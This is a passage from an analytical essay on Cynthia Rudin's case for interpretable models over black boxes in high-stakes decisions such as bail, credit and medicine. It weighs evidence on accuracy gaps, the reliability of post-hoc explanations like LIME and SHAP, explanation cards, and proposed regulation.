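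The tie with COMPAS is less clear evidence about complexity, since COMPAS may itself be a fairly simple model that its owner keeps secret. The tie is good evidence that courts don't gain accuracy from the secrecy or from the long questionnaire. Two other studies that Rudin cites, from 2013 and 2017, are more relevant to complexity. She co-wrote the later one. According to her summary, standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

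These results fit the argument about noise. If much of what determines a new arrest happens after the prediction, a more flexible model has little extra to learn from the record. The results don't show that flexible models would gain as little on a problem where the outcome depends mostly on information the analyst already has.

### Typing errors

Even if two models are equally accurate on a clean dataset, the one with more inputs gives clerks more opportunities to make mistakes. At the error rate of 1% per entry that Rudin supposes, and with independent errors, the chance that a form with *n* entries contains at least one error is

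$$1-0.99^{\,n}$$

| Entries on the form | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 130 | 73% |

The errors are probably not independent, because a tired clerk may make several mistakes on one form and none on the next twenty. If errors cluster like this, fewer forms contain errors, but those forms contain more of them.

A more serious objection is that an error in a long form often makes no difference. One wrong answer among 130 may change a score slightly, or not at all if the score doesn't use that question, while a wrong number of past offences can reverse the prediction of a three-rule list. Suppose half the errors in the three entries change the prediction, but only a tenth of the errors in the long form do. About 1.5% of people would then get the wrong prediction from the short list, compared with 12% from the long form. The two rates would be equal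 if only about one in 87 of the long form's errors changed the prediction. If only 26 entries were relevant, that figure would be about one in 17, which is more believable for a score that sorts people into a few broad categories.

So the calculation supports short models, though less strongly than comparing 73% with 5% suggests. It also shows how a model could lose accuracy in use without the loss appearing in a benchmark, because researchers who test it on a carefully cleaned table won't see the mistakes that busy clerks make.

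### A credit competition and a power grid

In 2018 FICO, a US credit-scoring company, held a competition on explaining machine-learning models. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted whether borrowers would default and then explain it. Rudin and her collaborators instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won the competition's Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the data.

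The competition shows that experienced people may not even look for an interpretable model because they assume it would be less accurate. It is limited evidence about accuracy in general, since it involved one dataset and Rudin was on the winning team. The credit data were also favourable to simple models. In the 2023 experiments on noise, the FICO and COMPAS datasets were among the noisier ones, which had more near-best trees than cleaner datasets such as one on car evaluation. The two most famous examples of simple models matching black boxes therefore come from noisy problems, where such a match is expected in theory.

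Rudin's main evidence that interpretability improves accuracy over a whole project is her own work on New York City's power grid. Her team aimed to predict electrical failures, including dangerous events in manholes. The data included accounting records about cables from as far back as the 1890s, free-text notes about faults, and results from a new inspection programme. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed version of the data. Rudin writes that the team made significant improvements by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, which corrected flaws in the data and exposed false assumptions about how it had arisen. The most accurate models they found were sparse and used meaningful variables.

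If a sparse model gives a large weight to a cable's recorded age, an engineer who knows that some of those dates are wrong will notice the problem and can have them corrected. Every algorithm that uses the dates, including black boxes, may then do better. An analyst could therefore use a readable model to repair the data and still deploy a black box, although the 1% difference suggests there would have been little reason to deploy one in New York.

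But the project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same faults another team would have found with a black box and good diagnostic tools. Researchers do sometimes find such faults in black boxes. In a 2018 study that Rudin mentions, Zech and colleagues noticed that their neural network for chest X-rays was using the word "portable", which appeared in some images because of the type of machine. Rudin and colleagues accept that improving the data without understanding the model may be possible, but think it would be much harder. This seems likely, but testing it would mean giving the same messy data to several teams and letting only some of them use interpretable models. The apartment experiments are another reason for caution, since people who saw a model's weights were sometimes worse at noticing its mistakes.

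### How large the gap is

The measured accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models depends heavily on which interpretable model is compared. The table shows AUCs that Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce from the explainable boosting machine developers' own benchmark. The interpretable models here are logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine, and the black boxes are random forests and XGBoost.

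| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosting machine | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.903 | 0.927 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.890 | 0.851 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.981 |

On the income data, logistic regression is 0.020 behind XGBoost, and an additive model with curves makes up the whole difference. On the small heart-disease dataset, XGBoost comes last, as the theory predicts when data are scarce, but the order of the other three models means little. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained the boosting machine on the heart data themselves, its AUC was 0.887, below the figure for logistic regression. Three datasets chosen by a method's own developers also can't establish an average difference in accuracy. The boosting machine gets some of its accuracy from pairwise terms, which even people who know machine learning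 can misread.

Very short models can lose more. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks. On average, random forests beat Chipper, the main transparent model, by a little under 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC. The paper calls the difference modest, but a fall in AUC from 0.85 to 0.75 would raise the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 15% to 25%, which would give a hospital good reason to hesitate. The paper also cites a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. That study also found that interpretable models weren't inherently easier to explain, so it only partly supports Rudin's position.

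Lighter constraints usually reduce accuracy less. For example, requiring credit models to be monotone lowered AUC by between 0.1% and 2.4% in Koklev's tests. The interpretable substitute for Mirai, an image model, had an AUC about 0.05 lower than Mirai's, although Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable networks needn't lose accuracy on images either.

Publication habits make all such figures less reliable. Rudin argues that journals and conferences reject papers that report small differences between algorithms, which encourages researchers to choose datasets that favour their own method and to tune rival methods carelessly. She notes that changing an algorithm's settings can affect performance more than switching algorithms. Selective datasets and careless tuning probably exaggerate the advantage of new black boxes, but people who develop interpretable models also need to publish, so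 they have the same incentives.

Pretrained models may be changing how interpretable models compare with black boxes on tabular data. TabPFN, for example, is a neural network pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. It takes a new table's training cases as input and predicts the remaining cases without further training. In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, pretraining could reduce estimation error while leaving the model as flexible as before. This would help most on small datasets, where simple models have had their clearest advantage. None of the comparisons above includes TabPFN or a similar model, so they can't show how far an additive model or scoring system now falls behind the best black box. Rudin's observation that algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data dates from 2019, when analysts normally trained each model on a single table. But randomness in the outcomes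 still limits every model's accuracy, so pretraining may make little difference to predictions of rearrest.

### When a small gap matters

You can't tell from AUC alone whether a small difference in it is important. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained three versions of the boosting machine to detect card fraud and tested them on about 71,000 transactions, 123 of them fraudulent.

| Version | Average AUC | Frauds caught | False alarms |
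|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.9828 | 97 | 10 |
| Tuned settings | 0.9832 | 93 | 13 |
| Tuned and pretrained | 0.9855 | 105 | 3 |

Tuning raised the AUC slightly, yet the model caught fewer frauds and raised more false alarms. Adding pretraining raised the AUC by another 0.002, and the model caught 12 more frauds than the tuned version. With so few frauds, some of these differences are due to chance. But AUC also averages over every possible cutoff for raising an alarm, while a bank has to use one. To find out how much accuracy it would lose with an interpretable model, a bank should compare the models at the cutoff it plans to use.

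The value of a small gain in accuracy also depends on the number of decisions. If a black box's error rate is half a percentage point lower, a clinic that assesses 200 patients a year would avoid one mistake a year. A few typing errors or one misleading variable could easily cancel that gain. A card company that checks a hundred million transactions would avoid 500,000 mistakes, and it could afford a large team to look for faults in a model nobody can read.

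## Whether explanations of black boxes can be relied on

Post-hoc explanations are supposed to help teams find faults in a black-box model and help the people it turns down understand why. Rudin objects, in the second premise of her argument, that these explanations are often wrong and that the people who rely on them can't tell when.

### One refusal, explained five ways

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is 20% or more. Nora owes $10,800 and has missed a payment. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the lender's model uses only these two facts:

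| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Debt of $10,000 or less** | 5% | 15% |
| **Debt over $10,000** | 10% | 40% |

Half of all applicants owe more than $10,000 and one in five has missed a payment, and the two are independent. The model predicts a 40% risk for one applicant, Nora, so the lender refuses her. The model is small enough to understand without an explanation, so it is easy to check each kind of explanation against what the model actually does.

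One kind of explanation is a simple model that stands in for the whole black box. An analyst runs many applicants through the black box, records its decisions and fits a short rule to them, such as "refuse anyone who has missed a payment". The rule matches the black box's decision to refuse Nora, but she would conclude from it that paying off debt can't help her, when doing so would cut her predicted risk to 15%.

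LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the black box for applicants similar to a single applicant. It generates made-up applicants who differ a little from Nora, gets the black box's prediction for each, and fits a linear model in which the most similar ones count most. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. Someone has to decide how far from Nora to look, and the explanation can depend heavily on that choice even when every calculation is correct. Suppose that only debt varies and all the made-up applicants count equally. If their debts are within $500 of hers, every prediction is 40%, and debt appears to have no effect. Within $2,000, the best-fitting line rises by about 8 percentage points per extra $1,000 of debt. Within $5,000, it rises by about 4.

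SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides up the gap between Nora's prediction and the average prediction:

$$f(x_0)=\Phi_1+\dots+\Phi_d+E(f(X))$$

Here $f(x_0)$ is Nora's predicted risk, $E(f(X))$ is the average predicted risk over all applicants, and each Φ is the share that SHAP assigns to one variable. The average risk is 11.5%. If everyone had Nora's level of debt, the average would be 16%, a rise of 4.5 points. If everyone had a missed payment, the average would be 27.5%, and giving them Nora's debt as well would raise it to 40%, a rise of 12.5 points. SHAP takes the mean of the two rises, so debt gets 8.5 points. The same method gives the missed payment 20 points, and 11.5 + 8.5 + 20 = 40.

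The shares add up exactly, but they are easy to misread. Without the extra debt, Nora's risk would be 15%, but she might subtract 8.5 from 40 and expect 31.5%, which would still mean a refusal.

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much a small change in that pixel would alter a model's output. If the lender also used a neural network to read a scan of Nora's bank statement, the map might highlight her closing balance. Nora would learn that this part of the page mattered, but not whether the balance was too low or the network had misread a digit.

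A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, Nora would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. This is true, since she would then owe $9,800, but a reduction of $800 would also have been enough. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls a counterfactual strong if it is the closest case with a different decision, so that no smaller change would have worked. Most algorithms used in practice search nearby until they find any case with a different decision, so they can't guarantee that it is the closest one.

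### The fidelity dilemma

Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere, since one that matched it everywhere would make the black box unnecessary.

This is a good argument against stand-ins such as the missed-payment rule, but not against every explanation, because some are much more limited claims. The counterfactual is a single claim about one applicant, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering a debt of $9,800. It can be entirely true without reproducing the rest of the table. Similarly, a proof that predicted risk never falls as debt rises is true of the whole model, even though it shows almost nothing else about it.

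A rule with exceptions can also be true if it comes with a figure for how often it holds. An explanation called an anchor combines a rule that fits the applicant with the rule's precision, which is the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision. For Nora, "has missed a payment" has a precision of 50%, because half of the people who have missed one owe $10,000 or less and get their loans. Adding "owes more than $10,000" raises the precision to 100%.

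An explanation can answer one question correctly without reproducing the model. But a correct explanation isn't necessarily useful. In an example from Günther and colleagues, an explanation merely repeats the prediction, so it is perfectly faithful but nobody learns anything from it.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, makes the related objection that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. This seems right about LIME. If Nora disputed the figure of 8 points per $1,000, the lender could truthfully reply that its model contains no such number. A counterfactual would be more useful to her because it is a claim about the lender's own model, and if it were false, the lender would have to admit that.

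### What 90% agreement means

Rudin also argues that if a stand-in model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, so people can't trust any of them. The share of misleading explanations could be lower than 10% or much higher.

The missed-payment rule agrees with the lender's model for 90% of applicants. The other 10% have missed a payment but owe $10,000 or less, so the rule would refuse them but the model approves them. The lender can avoid misleading anyone about these cases by withholding the explanation whenever the two outputs conflict, since it has both for every applicant.

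The harm comes from the cases where the rule and the model agree. Everyone the model refuses has both a missed payment and a debt of more than $10,000, but the rule gives the missed payment as the only reason. Although the rule agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it would lead all the refused people, who are the ones who need an explanation, to conclude wrongly that their debt made no difference.

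An even cruder rule, "approve everyone", also agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, because the model refuses only 10%, but it can't explain any of the refusals. A lender that reports how often its explanations agree with its model should therefore at least give a separate figure for refused applicants. The missed-payment rule would still score 100% on that figure, because comparing outputs doesn't test the reasons behind them.

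### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

The best-known dispute about this concerns race. In 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Part of the evidence was a model fitted to COMPAS scores, with race as one of its variables. According to Rudin, the model was linear, and ProPublica concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. She objects that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and that it may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

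A model fitted to explain a black box can reproduce every score in the data and still be wrong about how the black box works. Suppose a secret score depends only on age, giving 9 points at age 20 and 3 points at ages 30 and 40. In the data, half the people in group A are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. An analyst fits a straight line for age plus an adjustment for group. For group A, the line falls from 9 at age 20 to 3 at age 40, so it passes through 6 at age 30. The people in group B actually score 3, so the fitted model subtracts 3 points for belonging to group B. It now matches every score, but it wrongly implies that the secret score takes group into account.

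Real data are messier than this, and because COMPAS is secret, outsiders can't establish how much of the weight on race in ProPublica's model came from a poor fit. Rudin's criticism shows that ProPublica's conclusion didn't follow from its analysis, though the conclusion could still be true. She suggests calling models that approximate a black box "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica could then have reported a pattern in the scores without claiming to know how COMPAS produced them.

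ProPublica's findings on error rates don't have this weakness, because they compare recorded scores with recorded outcomes and don't depend on a theory of how COMPAS works. Among defendants who, by ProPublica's measure, did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated about 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

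They don't show the cause of the gap either. A score based only on age and past arrests could produce a similar gap if the two groups differ in those respects. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because an imperfect score generally can't equalise both measures when recorded reoffending differs between groups. People who disagree about which measure matters more would still disagree if they had the full formula.

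### When explanations look alike, and when they conflict

Saliency maps for different classes can be almost identical. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She points out that such maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the class. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but she says researchers often publish only the map for the correct class, which makes the problem hard to notice. Readers who see only a map that highlights the dog may take it as good evidence that the network recognised a dog.

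With tables and text, the more common problem is that explanation methods conflict with each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the prediction changes as each input changes. They trained a neural network to predict from seven variables whether COMPAS had rated a defendant as high or low risk, and had every method rank the variables by importance. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so variables near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. Conflict was worse on German credit data with 20 variables, and worse still on news text, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

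On images, agreement between explanation methods varied widely. The rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both methods worked with large patches. The rankings from two of the gradient methods, which worked with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often ran into such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey, people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

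Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that any of them is broken. According to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate the black box near one case, but they differ in how they define "near" and how they measure the approximation's error. They can therefore give different answers even about a model that anyone can read. Suppose a risk score is 3 points per missed payment plus 1 point per $1,000 of debt. Ranked by slope, missed payments matter more, 3 to 1. Another common method multiplies each slope by the applicant's own value. For Nora, who has one missed payment and $10,800 of debt, this gives 3 for the missed payment and 10.8 for the debt, so debt matters more. Both calculations are correct, yet in the tests on COMPAS these two methods consistently disagreed strongly.

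This does little to reassure Nora, since a lender could pick whichever method gives the reason it prefers. Providers can also manipulate explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) start from this possibility in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. It is also partly why Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, reject such explanations where the parties have opposing interests.

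### What one explanation reveals about a model

Even an honest and correct explanation may reveal very little. Günther and colleagues made this precise by asking how far an explanation narrows down the models that the lender might be using. They start with every model in some class that gives Nora the prediction she received. They then keep only the models that would also have given her the same explanation, and compare how flexible the two sets are. Their measure of flexibility is the Rademacher complexity:

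$$\text{complexity of }\mathcal F=\frac{1}{n}\,E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\sigma_1 f(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_n f(x_n)\big)\right]$$

Each $x_i$ is a randomly drawn applicant, and a coin toss decides whether each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1. "Sup" means the highest value that any model in the set can reach. A flexible set scores highly because it contains a model that matches almost any pattern of coin tosses. The explanation is informative if the set of models that remains has a lower complexity than the set Günther and colleagues started with.

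If Nora knows that the lender's model is linear, she can work out the whole model from its prediction for her and its slopes at her position. But if it could be any smooth function, she can't learn anything useful about other applicants from those slopes, because somebody could take any model, bend it within a tiny region around Nora until it had the right slopes, and leave the rest unchanged. Preventing this requires a limit on how quickly the slopes can change, not just on how steep the function can be.

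Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even though SHAP draws on predictions for many other people. Nora's SHAP values depend only on the overall average prediction and on predictions for people who share at least one exact value with her. A deep enough tree can give any predictions to a finite sample of other people by using tiny leaves that contain nobody who shares a value with her. If the tree has a fixed depth limit, SHAP is informative, provided that the sample in the test is large enough.

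The same holds for additive models, even though SHAP recovers their curves exactly. Nora would learn the height of the debt curve at $10,800, but if the lender could make the curve arbitrarily jagged, she would learn nothing about an applicant who owes $10,810. Publishing the whole curve avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer additive models to SHAP values.

These results concern worst cases. A real lender's model is probably much less jagged than the proofs allow, and an engineer who knows this can reasonably draw wider conclusions from an explanation. Nora doesn't know this, and she can't learn it from the explanation. One remedy is to guarantee that the explanation differs only slightly between similar applicants. Slopes then become informative even when the model may be any smooth function of limited steepness.

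### Useful simplifications

The philosopher Will Fleisher defended post-hoc explanations in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it helps people understand why a sealed container may burst when heated. In Fleisher's view, a post-hoc explanation can give real understanding of a black box in the same way, even though the black box works quite differently from the explanation.

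This is a serious answer to Rudin's dilemma because, on this view, an explanation can be worth having without being right everywhere. It also suggests that people need to know roughly where an explanation fails. Engineers know that the ideal gas law fails near the point where a gas turns to liquid, for instance, and they stop using it there. But Nora doesn't know where the line that LIME fits to her case stops being accurate. An idealisation also has to keep the factors that make the difference. A stand-in that leaves out a minor variable is still a simplification, but one that gives race a weight it doesn't have in the real model is mistaken.

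Explanations are easier to defend as tools for finding faults. Rudin herself writes that even an explainable model would have revealed that a chest X-ray network was relying on the word "portable". An engineer can tolerate many false leads because she can test them. If a saliency map highlights the word, she can blank it out and see whether the prediction changes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. It also proposes training networks so that different explanation methods disagree less. This would be a real improvement if it works by making the network simpler, but two methods can also agree and both be misleading.

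Faults that nobody suspects are harder to find. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on misleading signals planted in the data, then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal this to a user who didn't know what the signal was. They concluded that the explanations may fail to do so. An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on the word "portable" on an X-ray knows where to look on the map, but without that suspicion may see only a patch near the edge.

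### Advice that an applicant can follow

Many refused applicants mainly want to know what to do next, and a counterfactual seems well suited to this purpose. Rudin objects that the easiest change differs between people. One applicant might find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt and raise her savings by half, another to find a job that pays $500 more a week. To recommend the easier option, the lender would need to know how hard each would be for the applicant, which is difficult to find out and may change once she starts trying.

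The lender could avoid part of this problem by listing several options and letting the applicant choose. That wouldn't help if the list were very long or if every option proved harder than expected. Still, knowing even one change that works would help Nora.

A more awkward problem is that applicants can't change one fact and keep the rest the same. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and learns that she would have qualified with $14,000. She raises her income to $55,000, saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34. The counterfactual described a 32-year-old earning $50,000, so she has assumed that higher earnings can't hurt her and that being two years older doesn't matter. With a complicated model, either assumption may be false.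 In a random forest that Günther and colleagues plot, an applicant who worked more hours than the counterfactual suggested could lose the approval again.

In Nora's case, any debt of $10,000 or less would be enough, whatever her age when she reapplied. She couldn't know this from being told about the $1,000.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should attach a card stating what a person can and can't conclude from it. They built one from old German credit data, with amounts in marks. It contains the following information:

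- The lender refused the applicant because she has no savings, and she should save 100 marks before applying again.
- This advice holds for any larger amount too, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference.
- If her job or the number of people who depend on her changes, the decision may change as well.
- Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved, get the same decision and the same advice.

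The card would keep her from assuming that nothing else matters. It also shows that, under this model, opening a checking account could put a loan at risk. Few people would expect that, and an applicant or auditor could ask the lender about it. Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual is informative, as defined in their earlier paper, if it comes with a region in which it stays valid. The region might be tiny, but the card would show this.

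Their card for SHAP is meant for doctors. It shows the SHAP values of the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, with a band for how much the predictions change when only one variable, such as age, changes. In one example, the SHAP value for age rises with age among similar patients, but the patient's predicted risk of heart disease falls as her age increases, because the SHAP values of other variables change at the same time. The band is very wide in this case, which serves as a warning not to read the plot as a forecast of how risk changes with age.

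The loan card describes a decision tree, so the lender might have done better to show the applicant the tree, or at least her path through it. A card would be more valuable for a large forest or a neural network, but it would also be harder to make, because the provider has to establish that a decision holds throughout a region, and testing a sample of points can't guarantee that. Günther and colleagues leave tests with users to future work and admit that the SHAP card is technical. In the apartment experiments, some people who saw more of a model became worse at noticing its mistakes, so applicants and doctors may not read a card as its designers intend.

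## Whether interpretable models should be required for high-stakes decisions

An explanation card helps people deal with a black box that a lender or hospital has already chosen. Rudin would rather limit which models lenders and hospitals can choose, and she suggests two rules.

The first rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model exists "with the same level of performance". Selling a black box anyway might count as false advertising. The second, weaker rule would allow an organisation to introduce a black box but require it to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Customers could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth having, and the organisation would at least have to try an interpretable method.

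Neither rule bans a black box that predicts better than every interpretable alternative, though many critics of Rudin's position assume that they do. She expects the first rule to stop companies from selling models that predict reoffending, and possibly from selling credit scores. She also admits that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

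### What a regulator would have to define

Rudin holds that interpretability means something different in each field. If so, a single legal definition wouldn't suit both bail decisions and mammogram readings. A regulator would have to write a definition for each field or let companies write their own, and a company would choose one its product already meets.

It isn't clear whether a model constrained only to be monotone would satisfy a requirement to use interpretable models. Rudin lists monotonicity among the constraints that make a model interpretable, but a large neural network with only that constraint is still a black box. Read literally, her first rule would ban the network and also allow it as a replacement for other black boxes.

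If monotone models count as interpretable, the rule would do little more than make lenders add monotonicity constraints wherever these don't reduce accuracy. That would prevent some absurdities, such as a customer lowering her predicted risk by paying later, but it wouldn't help a refused applicant find a typing error in her data. If only fully transparent models count, the rule would help her much more, but it would apply less often because fewer such models can match a black box's accuracy.

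A regulator could list what people must be able to do with a model instead of requiring it to be "interpretable". For example, a rule for bail might require that defendants be able to calculate their own scores by hand from their files. The monotone network would fail this requirement, and nobody would have to decide where it belongs on a spectrum of interpretability.

Equal performance is also hard to establish. Suppose a court tests a black box and a scoring system on the same 1,000 people, and each model is right about 50 people whom the other gets wrong. Their error rates in the test are equal, but the true difference could be about two percentage points in either direction. With 100,000 people and the same rate of disagreement, the uncertainty shrinks to about 0.2 points. Two models rarely have exactly the same error rate, so a company with enough data could often show that its black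 box is slightly better and avoid the rule.

The rule would therefore need a margin, such as half a percentage point, and the right margin depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The regulator would also have to decide which measure of accuracy to use, and what to do if the interpretable model matches the black box overall but does worse for a minority.

A failed search for an accurate interpretable model doesn't prove that none exists. Even a certificate of optimality from CORELS covers only rule lists, not scoring systems or additive models. Rudin would make the organisation that produces the black box responsible for the search, but that organisation has a reason not to search very hard. She argues that under her second proposal, an organisation that tested interpretable methods carelessly would risk criticism. That risk is small unless critics can repeat the test, so a regulator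 would probably need to give an independent group access to the data.

The term "high-stakes" also needs limits. Most of Rudin's examples are decisions about one person, but one is a public forecast. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used an air-quality model from the company BreezoMeter that rated the air as good and ideal for outdoor activities. Several other models showed dangerous pollution, and people reported that ash had covered their cars. A rule limited to decisions about individuals would miss this case, but a rule for every prediction that could affect someone's health might cover ordinary weather apps.

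A model can also meet any definition of interpretability and still be objectionable. Rudin traces scoring systems back to the Burgess model of 1928, which predicted whether offenders would break the terms of their release and gave them points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". The scoring was simple enough that anyone could have done the addition and seen what was wrong with the model. Rudin and colleagues accept that a readable model may lead people to distrust it, and they consider this an advantage.

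### Reliability without understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should be judged the way treatments are, by careful testing. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors were right to use both because there was good evidence that patients got better. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argued in 2021 that a doctor can be justified in believing the output of an opaque system if there are good signs that the system is reliable, such as a history of successful use.

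This is a good argument against insisting on interpretability no matter how much accuracy is lost. It is much weaker against Rudin's first proposal, which rules out a black box only when an interpretable model performs as well. But there is still disagreement about what counts as performing as well. A black box with five years of successful trials has better evidence behind it than a scoring system that matched it last month on one dataset. A hospital could reasonably keep the black box until someone has tested the scoring system as thoroughly.

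A good record is also less reassuring for a model than for a drug. An aspirin tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, but a medical model can lose accuracy when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. Rudin adds that trusting such a model means trusting the whole database used to train it, including how complete it was and how people processed it.

In some fields, acting on a model's prediction can make it impossible to check whether the prediction was right. A surgeon eventually learns whether each patient recovered, but if a model rates a defendant as dangerous and the judge keeps him in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have offended after release. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse. A model could wrongly rate thousands of people as dangerous without any of those mistakes appearing in its record.

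Some black boxes used in medicine wouldn't meet London's standard. Rudin and colleagues cite fertility clinics, where black boxes that have not gone through randomised controlled trials influence which embryos become children. If reliability justifies using an opaque system, these models need trials before clinics use them.

Doctors also need to know more than whether a model is reliable. Durán and Jongsma themselves say that a trustworthy result isn't enough to justify acting on it, because ethical questions remain. For example, a doctor may have a reliable estimate that a treatment will extend a patient's life by three months and still not know whether the patient would want it.

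In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam agreed with Rudin in rejecting post-hoc explanations as a way to reassure doctors about individual predictions. However, they recommended thorough validation instead of interpretable models. A hospital can do both by validating several models and choosing the most interpretable of those that pass. The two remedies conflict only if no interpretable model passes, in which case Rudin's first rule would allow the black box. Validation matters most for medical images, where even the interpretable networks contain large parts that nobody can follow.

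### The surgeon with the higher cure rate

In 2020 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton asked people to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Banning it would mean about 100 fewer cures per 1,000 patients, which is a very large loss to accept in order to understand how the surgeon works.

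Rudin and colleagues reply that this is a false choice, since an interpretable robotic surgeon, once built, would offer both understanding and a better chance of survival. They see no reason to expect it to perform worse than the black box, because interpretable networks have done well on the hardest computer vision tests.

This reply is more useful to a research funder than to a patient who needs an operation this month and can't wait for a machine that doesn't exist. It also overstates the evidence. The interpretable networks for birds and mammograms were often somewhat less accurate than competing models, and recognising a bird is a very different task from removing a tumour.

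Rudin's first rule wouldn't make Hinton's black-box surgeon illegal, because his example includes no interpretable system with the same cure rate. Her second rule would only require the surgeon's makers to report how well interpretable methods perform. His example does count against banning all black boxes from high-stakes work.

The comparison also takes the AI surgeon's 90% cure rate for granted. A hospital would need to know which patients the AI had treated and whether they resembled its own. If the AI had operated mostly on early cancers, its cure rate could be higher than the human's even if it was the worse surgeon. A trial that compared the two on similar patients would reveal this, while inspecting how the model works would not.

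### Judges are opaque too

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many demands for transparency hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. When a judge explains why she refused bail, she describes what she believed and what she wanted to prevent, not what her brain was doing, and her stated reasons may not be what led to her decision. On this view, people should expect from algorithms only the kind of explanation they expect from each other.

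In 2022, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard under which algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. I think the case for this shouldn't depend on scale alone, though scale is a large part of it.

A judge with an odd prejudice affects the cases in her own court, and a defendant can appeal to a different judge. If a whole state uses one model, the model's mistakes affect every court, including the one that hears the appeal.

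Nobody can reduce a judge's reasoning to a few rules, but if a three-rule list predicts as well as a secret score, a court can publish the list with almost no effort. Judges' opacity is therefore no reason to choose the secret score.

Judges also have to combine a model's score with their own judgment, and to do that correctly they need to know what went into the score. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. Suppose a defendant has a risk score of 6 out of 10, and the judge thinks that such a serious charge should add 2. If the score already included the charge, raising it to 8 would count the charge twice. If it didn't, but the judge assumed it did, the score would stay at 6 and the charge wouldn't be counted at all.

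Rudin and colleagues go further and argue that black boxes turn computer-aided medical decisions into automated ones, because doctors can't follow the reasoning. This is plausible when a doctor has no time to question the model's output. But in the apartment experiments, people followed an opaque model about as closely as a readable one, so readability alone may not stop people from deferring to a model.

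### Gaming

Some people argue that models should be kept secret because publishing them would let people cheat. Rudin replies that if people can cheat a model, its designers probably built it badly. For example, a person who improves her credit score should have become a safer borrower. Rudin quotes a paper by Chang and colleagues, which argues that if product ratings measure quality accurately, revealing how they work could help companies make better products.

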